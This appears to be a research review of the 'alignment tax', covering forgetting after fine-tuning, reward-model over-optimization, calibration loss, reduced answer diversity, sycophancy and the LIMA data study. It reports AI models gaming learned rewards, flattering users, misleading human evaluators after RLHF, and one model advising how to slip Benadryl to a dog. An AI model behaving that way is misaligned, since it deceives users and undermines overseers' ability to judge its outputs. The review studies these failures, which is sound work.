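Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same conclusion about on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks, then tested them on the other two, on harder mathematics, and on two safety datasets. The table shows the gain on the training task and the average loss on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small gain.

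| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
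| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning on one task sometimes caused severe losses on others. In a test of ordinary conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6 percent before this tuning, 42.0 percent after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, and 0.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning on them.

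When Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, the losses usually stayed about the same, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. The penalty was therefore not the main reason that GRPO caused so little forgetting.

They also found a correlation of 0.52 between the KL divergence and forgetting across all their models, tasks and methods. This isn't directly comparable with an R², but a straight line with that correlation would account for only 27 percent of the variation in forgetting.

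Part of the difference is that the same divergence can correspond to different losses on different tasks. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 71 and no loss, while supervised fine-tuning on following instructions produced a smaller divergence, 61, and a loss of 26 points. Noise may also have lowered the correlation, because Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Within each task, GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, but divergence did not reliably rank the supervised runs against one another.

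One of their results appears to conflict with the theory behind *RL's Razor*. They trained some models on right answers that the starting model had written before training. In the example with solutions A and B, such a dataset would contain three A's for every B, the same proportions as the closest policy that is always right. These models still forgot badly. The theory describes where training should end up with unlimited data, but here each prompt had at most five answers, and a model can imitate those answers so closely that it moves far past the ideal mixture. Generating new answers at the start of every epoch mostly prevented the problem, and takes much less computation than generating them at every step.

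### Why InstructGPT went the other way

InstructGPT's results do not fit either paper. On the eight few-shot tests, the supervised version of the largest model lost half a point on average, and the PPO version without pretraining text mixed in lost seven. Shenfeld and colleagues cite InstructGPT as a case where the KL penalty helped reduce forgetting, but even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore the smallest model's reading scores.

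PPO might have lost more because it also learned more. *RL's Razor* compared models at equal accuracy on the new task, whereas labelers clearly preferred the PPO models' answers to the supervised models'. Lin and colleagues found that losses grew with the reward, but a model can learn more without losing more. On arithmetic puzzles, Llama gained more than twice as much from GRPO as from supervised fine-tuning and lost nothing.

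Another possible reason, where the divergence is measured, explains little. The KL penalty in InstructGPT and the predictor in *RL's Razor* both use prompts from the new task, so by that paper's rule a much stronger penalty should have reduced forgetting. The penalty averages over the trained model's answers and the predictor over the starting model's, but both ways of averaging predicted forgetting well in the toy experiment, with R² of 0.93 and 0.96 respectively.

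A more promising explanation is that a penalty limits how far the model moves without controlling the direction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, point out that an update which makes a model safer can also move it in a direction that makes it worse at general tasks. Their method calculates which updates would affect a few small sets of general examples, and removes that part from each safety update g:

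g_new = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found from the general examples. To a first approximation, the remaining update leaves performance on those examples unchanged. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised safety training's average improvement from 34.0 to 42.7 percent. That average combines safety with general abilities, so it does not show how much of the alignment tax the method removed. Sun and colleagues describe this kind of interference as only one of several causes.

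The difference between learned and verifiable rewards is probably more important. With a verifiable reward, a model that always answers correctly already gets the maximum reward, so GRPO stops changing it. A reward model's score has no such maximum, so PPO can keep raising it long after the answers are good enough, moving the policy further from where it began.

Lin and colleagues' OpenLLaMA experiment supports this. Their model trained on its own recent answers, much like the model in the version of Chen and colleagues' experiment that mostly avoided forgetting. But a learned reward model chose the answers, and OpenLLaMA forgot steadily. It had already been trained as an assistant, which suggests that the tax doesn't appear only when a base model first becomes one. However, Anthropic's larger models also trained on a learned reward in 2022 and lost nothing on seven tests, most of them multiple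 choice. Training one model on the same prompts with each kind of reward, and comparing the results at equal divergence, would be a better test than comparing papers.

### Safety training on reasoning models

Very little safety training can cause large losses in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training a Qwen model on worked solutions. They trained it for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two datasets. Every answer in DirectRefusal had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the answers in SafeChain contained long reasoning.

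| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

All figures are percentages. AIME and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests doctorate-level science. Reasoning training had made the model much better at these tests but also much more willing to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers.

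On eight processors, the training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. Neither dataset contained ordinary questions, so nothing in the training discouraged the model from changing how it answered them. With DirectRefusal, the model may have learned to stop thinking early. That would lower its mathematics scores without erasing any knowledge, but Huang, Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that another group found a better balance between safety and reasoning ability when the safety data contained shorter reasoning, so longer reasoning is not always better.

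The results for two other models fit the findings on on-policy data better. SafeChain's answers came from a version of DeepSeek-R1. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on them, presumably because they resembled its own outputs, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 percent. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

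Huang, Hu and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. Their evidence covers only supervised fine-tuning, the method that caused the most forgetting in the other experiments. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the last stage of R1's training, aiming to improve reasoning and safety together. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposes a similar approach for safety training. It begins with a short supervised stage, then selects moderately difficult examples and applies reinforcement learning with several verifiable rewards.

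### Preference pairs that cause forgetting

When a method such as DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, the choice of comparisons affects how much the model forgets. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, examined three properties of each pair of answers.

The reference margin measures how strongly the model already favors one answer before DPO begins. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, with lengths |y_w| and |y_l| in tokens, it is

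log π_ref(y_w | x) / |y_w| − log π_ref(y_l | x) / |y_l|

If the tokens of the preferred answer have an average log probability of −1.0 and those of the rejected answer −1.5, the margin is 0.5. A large positive margin means the model already strongly favors the preferred answer, so more training changes the model without teaching it much. A large negative margin means training has to overturn a strong existing preference. Kim and colleagues expected training in both cases to cause forgetting.

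The length gap is the difference in token count between the two answers. DPO adds up log ratios over all the tokens in an answer, so when one answer is much longer than the other, its length can count for more than its quality. The third property is word overlap, which measures how closely a pair's vocabulary resembles that of general benchmark questions.

The researchers sorted Anthropic's comparison data into five equal groups by each property in turn, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each group separately. They measured forgetting as the average drop on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions. When the data was sorted by reference margin, forgetting rose steadily from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 3.48 in the highest. When it was sorted by length gap, forgetting rose less regularly, from 0.38 to 2.19. Word overlap did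 not predict forgetting, but it did predict how well the model learned the preferences. The improvement was 3.8 points in the group with the least overlap and 1.7 in the group with the most.

Kim and colleagues combined the three into one risk score and kept the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest risk. The table shows the results for harmlessness. The gain is the increase in how often the model gives a higher probability to the preferred answer in a test pair than to the rejected one.

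| Training data | Llama: loss | Llama: gain | Qwen: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| A random 5 percent | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| The selected 5 percent | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, nearly all of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data, since a random 5 percent reduced forgetting almost as much as the selected pairs did. Selection mainly made the remaining training more effective. For Qwen, selection also reduced forgetting noticeably. Kim and colleagues did not have people judge the models' answers, and a model that assigns higher probability to better answers does not necessarily write better ones.

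### One training run, three different losses

An average over several tests can hide a severe loss on one of them. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 pairs of answers about company filings, using a form of DPO with an added term that keeps the preferred answers probable. The training changed 0.034 percent of the parameters. Yuan repeated it with eight random seeds and compared each resulting model with the supervised model it started from.

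Accuracy at extracting details from a filing fell by 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy at writing a command for a software tool fell by 3.52 points. Accuracy at sorting a request into one of five categories, by writing a label such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE, fell by 30 points, from 93.75 to 63.6 percent. The average loss over the three tasks is about 11 points, which is not close to the loss on any of them.

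Most of the training pairs rewarded answers of about 200 words, and none involved sorting requests. Part of the damage was to the format of the answers, as the model began to invent labels that looked right but did not exist, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. It did this in 20 percent of cases midway through training and 11 percent at the end. The share of answers with a valid but wrong label kept rising, to 26 percent, so the model had also become worse at the task itself.

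Exact-match scoring would have falsely shown a loss on the extraction task. Midway through training, only 62 percent of answers matched the expected text exactly, but 99 percent were right when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same. OpenAI's zero-shot DROP scores may have exaggerated the alignment tax for a similar reason.

Yuan's results come from one small model, artificial preferences that were easy to learn, and three narrow tasks, so the 30-point loss is not an estimate of the loss from a large developer's training. With different random seeds, the same training on the same data gave final accuracies on the sorting task ranging from 49 to 77 percent, so comparing two single runs is risky.

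### Adding alignment data to reinforcement learning

OpenAI published a more encouraging result in June 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model turned these into realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good response. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one model on a mix of 5 percent new data and 95 percent OpenAI's standard data. A second model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard data.

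The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behavior, by an average of 9.1 points over all 53. It also scored higher on every test of capability:

| Test | Standard mixture | With 5 percent trait data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.7 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | 4.8 |
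| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | 7.1 |
| Following instructions | 16.4 | 17.6 | 1.2 |

The differences in science and software engineering are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. Those in mathematics (p = 0.11) and following instructions (p = 0.61) could easily be due to chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not explain why conversations about fairness or medical advice should improve programming, and they claim only that the alignment data did not harm the capabilities they tested. One small drawback was that refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent.

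Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, so their figures included all the losses from alignment training. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two models that had both gone through reinforcement learning, so their comparison would miss any loss the two models shared. If the standard mixture had lowered some ability by 10 points in both models, the difference between them would be zero. Their result is therefore good evidence that replacing 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data with alignment data can leave performance unchanged or improve it, but it does not measure the total loss from post-training.

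Measuring how much performance current models lose through tuning would require testing the same model before any post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but developers may no longer have a true base model to test.

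## 2022 to 2026: losses that capability benchmarks miss

Benchmarks such as MMLU measure how often a model answers correctly, but not how sure it was or whether it would have dropped a right answer because a user disagreed. Training on human preferences can make a model's confidence less reliable and make it more likely to give in to users, without lowering its score. It can also lead to answers that people like less. In OpenAI's 2020 experiment, people liked the summaries less and less while the reward model's scores kept rising.

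### A law for over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with InstructGPT's prompts and demonstrations. Paying people to judge thousands of model versions would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

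They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, so no parameters change. The other way was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score R followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon it starts to decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

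The PPO formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.12, quality peaks at d = 10.3, a divergence of 106, with a gain of 1.2. If β falls to 0.10, the peak moves to a divergence of 403 and the gain rises to 2.0. A larger reward model has roughly this effect, because under PPO α was nearly the same at every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew.

More comparisons also raised the peak, though less regularly. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and so gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

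### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Ordinary noise explains part of the shortfall. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance, then only half the apparent gain from choosing answers by score is real, and the rest is lucky error. Quality still rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain the decline after the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any the labelers saw. They had seen policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

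One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model thus scored a pothole above the sponge, and its scores are treated as the truth in this experiment. The formulas describe how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

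### What helps, and how much

The KL penalty did less than its place in the recipe suggests. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at a given divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. The result is compatible with InstructGPT's poor ratings when OpenAI removed the penalty. Those runs had a fixed length, so the unpenalized policy presumably diverged too far.

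Collecting more comparisons has steeply diminishing returns, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their model treats the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and reveals nothing about any others, so the most it can do is identify the best of those 2M. A limit K on the divergence also restricts how selective a policy can be. Together these give

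gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38 percent. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to √log M (R² = 0.992). A fit to log M was almost as good (0.990), but a fit to √M was much worse (0.803). The researchers selected among answers from a fixed policy and did not train one, so the figure of 2.3 should not be applied to PPO. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

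To limit over-optimization, Anthropic and Meta retrained their reward models on answers from the latest policy. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a PPO run of total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final quality, if α and β stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed over-optimization, but the gains shrank with each round.

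Retraining the reward model can even make it worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the policy generates the answers in the reward model's next training set. If the policy has found a weakness in the reward model, that set fills up with bad answers that score well, and retraining may reinforce the errors of a reward model too small to represent people's real preferences. PPO ignores the policy's influence on retraining because it treats the reward model as fixed. A far-sighted policy would avoid overrated answers, since having them judged would lower its later scores. Gauthier and colleagues add a term to the reward that estimates this influence, and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model it led to better answers than ordinary repeated RLHF.

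Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization under PPO also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one under these methods. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model.

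### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts N predictions into bands by confidence, compares the average confidence in each band B with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that post-training, which included PPO, made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's calibration error was 0.007, meaning its confidence was off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the error was 0.074. The same training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

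*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining produces good calibration without directly training for it. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions and right on 60 percent of them. It could lower its loss by being less confident on that group, and long pretraining should make such an easy improvement. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but reinforcement learning maximizes reward instead. If one answer is right 60 percent of the time and every other answer is right less often, a policy earns the most reward by always giving that answer, which amounts to 100 percent confidence.

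One test of calibration sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. The size of the largest group was used as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated across trivia and mathematics, even with fewer than a billion parameters. The base and supervised versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were better calibrated than the version trained with DPO.

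Base models, which have had no preference training, also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned in writing before answering, presumably because a model cannot estimate how likely an answer is until it has done the work. Current models are trained to reason this way, so some of their miscalibration would probably remain without RLHF.

The loss is easy to miss because accuracy usually rises at the same time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. All figures are percentages.

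| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

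Every model became more accurate, but calibration worsened by 15.8 points on average. Most of this loss came from the training itself, and 2.7 points came from the chat format that marks who is speaking.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen3, with lower calibration error after post-training at every size. The results may differ because the tests count different things. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the model's confidence in all four options of a question, so its confidence in wrong options it did not choose also affected the result. The conflict is a reason not to treat any single figure as the effect of post-training on calibration.

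### Recovering the lost calibration

Much of the information needed for calibration seems to survive RLHF. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) examined an Anthropic RLHF model that looked badly miscalibrated, and divided its log probabilities by a temperature of 2.5. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 99 percent to 86 percent without changing which option ranks first. The same temperature largely fixed the problem on several tests, although the researchers warned that heavier training might do damage that this adjustment could not repair.

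A base model can also help correct a post-trained model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma base model to adjust that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and cut the calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 percent without labeled answers. The method depends on developers continuing to publish base models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own than in the same answer attributed to the user. The average gap was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right therefore makes the model's stated confidence more realistic, and requires changing only the prompt.

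Other remedies change the training. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right, so *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) calibrates the reward during PPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it, with supervision, on its own correct solutions. The model's calibration error was then 0.034, compared with 0.135 after further reinforcement learning on the same data.

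Developers have had little reason to adopt any of this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as high as one that abstains when uncertain.

### Fewer different answers

The concentration of probability that harms calibration also makes answers more alike. Supervised fine-tuning on varied examples spreads probability over many good answers, but reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, so a policy can write the same good story every time without lowering its reward.

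In 2023, Kirk and colleagues tested how RLHF affects generalization and the variety of answers, using models trained to summarize and to follow instructions. RLHF models performed better than supervised ones on inputs unlike those in training, and the advantage grew as the inputs differed more from the training data. But when the researchers sampled several answers to one prompt, the RLHF models' answers were much less varied. A benchmark that takes one answer per question would have recorded the improvement but missed the loss of variety.

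The 2025 paper on "Verbalized Sampling" puts part of the blame on the labelers. People tend to prefer familiar, typical text even when it is no better, so the reward contains a bonus for typicality. If the bonus is τ log π_ref(y | x), where π_ref is the starting model, then the ideal policy from the derivation of DPO becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + τ/β) · e^(r_true(x, y)/β)

where r_true is the reward without the bonus and β is the KL coefficient. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the starting model is three times as likely to tell the first. If τ/β is 4, the exponent is 5, and the ideal policy is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely to tell it. A small bias in the labels is enough, because β is usually small too.

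The proposed remedy is to ask the model for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one. This helps because a typical list has to contain several jokes, whereas the most typical single joke is always the same. In creative writing, this method produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. The model could therefore still produce varied outputs, but a user has to know how to ask for them.

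### Pleasing the judge

Even a reward model that predicted its labelers perfectly would learn their mistakes. Length is the simplest example. Labelers had favored longer summaries in 2020, and in 2023 Singhal and colleagues reproduced most of RLHF's gains over the supervised model by running PPO with a reward that depended only on answer length. In the DPO experiments, correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimization.

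Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is more harmful. Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants in 2023. The assistants changed correct answers when users challenged them and adjusted their feedback on a text to match what the user seemed to think of it. In Anthropic's comparison data, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

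People can also become less accurate judges of a model's answers as the model trains on their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had a limited time to decide whether a model's answers were right. After RLHF, the error rate rose for 71 percent of evaluators on questions when training used a task-specific reward model, for 76 percent when it used a general one, and for 90 percent on programming tasks. On the questions, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so they had not become careless. The programming figure is the largest but has the weakest statistical support, with a p-value of 0.049 compared with 0.003 for the other two.

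On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

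The usual tests had not detected the problem, and the new model did well in both offline evaluations and trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on these results. It then promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release.

### Is this an alignment tax?

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* discusses InstructGPT's lower benchmark scores as an alignment tax and covers over-optimization under a separate heading. The distinction is useful because an alignment tax is the capability lost in making a model aligned, and a sycophantic or over-optimized model is not aligned. Training has improved such a model less than its win rates suggest.

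The four losses can be sorted by whether a perfect reward would eliminate them. Over-optimization and sycophancy would disappear, because the reward would fall whenever quality did. They are failures to align, so they reduce the benefit of alignment rather than add to the alignment tax. If some of the preference for InstructGPT came from length or confident wording, the 85 percent figure overstates its benefit, whether or not its French got worse.

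Even a flawless judge would leave most of the loss of variety, because scoring one answer at a time doesn't reward a policy for producing different ones. This loss is a real alignment tax on anyone who wants ten different ideas. Poor calibration is harder to classify. Training weakened an ability the base model had, as with translation, but OpenAI had also asked its labelers to reward honest uncertainty, so poor calibration is partly a failure to meet one of the training's goals.

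An alignment tax discourages companies from alignment training, but sycophancy can also encourage more of the training that causes it. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model, so competition for their approval pushes a company towards such training.

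## 2023 to 2026: whether a thousand good examples are enough

For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected about 13,000 written answers and rankings for another 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning. Fourteen months after the InstructGPT paper, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a strong base model needs far less. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, without comparison data or reinforcement learning. People liked its answers at least as much as those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO.

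Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style of text to produce when it answers people. On this view, a base model can already write in many formats, and tuning mainly gets it to write as an assistant. This fits OpenAI's description of its own training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Zhou and colleagues also made the testable prediction that a small set of examples should be enough if a model has only a format to learn.

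### The thousand examples

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on answers. The researchers took the top answer to each question they sampled if its score was at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. From wikiHow, they used an article's title as the prompt and its text as the answer. They wrote their own 200 answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because this had helped in early experiments.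 Thirteen of their prompts were harmful requests, which they partly or fully refused in their answers.

LIMA had less than a tenth as many examples as InstructGPT's supervised set, but about as much text. The averages in the table imply that LIMA's answers totaled about 685,000 tokens, more than half of them from wikiHow, although the researchers cut off texts at 2,048 tokens. InstructGPT's training and validation answers totaled about 620,000 tokens. LIMA mostly saved labor, because internet users had already written most of its answers.

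### How people judged the answers

For each of 300 test prompts, crowdworkers compared an answer from LIMA with one from another model. All figures are percentages.

| Other model | Preferred LIMA | Tie | Preferred the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 65 billion parameters | 53 | 21 | 26 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44 | 21 | 35 |
| Bard (Google) | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24 | 22 | 54 |
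| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 |

The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative because both models started from the same LLaMA model. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples with answers written by text-davinci-003, yet crowdworkers preferred LIMA's answers twice as often as Alpaca's.

The result against text-davinci-003 is weaker. If people had no preference between the two models, a gap at least as large as 44 to 35 percent on 300 prompts would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The two also had different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a thousand examples instead of RLHF. Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA's answers were as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases, but most of those were ties. When crowdworkers had a preference, they picked GPT-4 about three times as often as LIMA.

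The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half of them excellent and found that 12 percent failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. One user wanted something that would "look natural" to slip into the food of a neighbor's noisy dog. LIMA recommended Benadryl and gave guidelines for administering it.

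### Quality, diversity and quantity

To find out what made training data effective, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data averaged 3.83, compared with 3.33 for unfiltered data from the same site. Training on wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions, gave an average of 3.49.

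OpenAI's comparison with FLAN and T0 did not separate the effect of answer quality from that of the choice of tasks. Comparing the two Stack Exchange sets comes closer to isolating answer quality, although their questions were not identical. The evidence on diversity is less clear because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledged, wikiHow and Stack Exchange also differ in other ways.

The researchers then increased the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 examples to 32,000, and the grades did not improve. This shows only that more examples of one kind stopped helping. Another experiment suggests that adding a missing kind can help a great deal. LIMA's training data contained no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live chats. After the researchers added 30 such conversations to the thousand examples and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and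 the share of excellent responses rose from 45 to 76 percent.

### Developers who cut their data

Meta reached a similar view when it built its next chat models. *Llama 2* reports that results improved notably when the researchers set aside millions of examples from other sources and used several thousand of their own. They found that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough and stopped at 27,540. They also found that data from different annotation companies could produce markedly different models. But Meta then shifted its effort to human comparisons, so it still saw a need for a great deal of other training.

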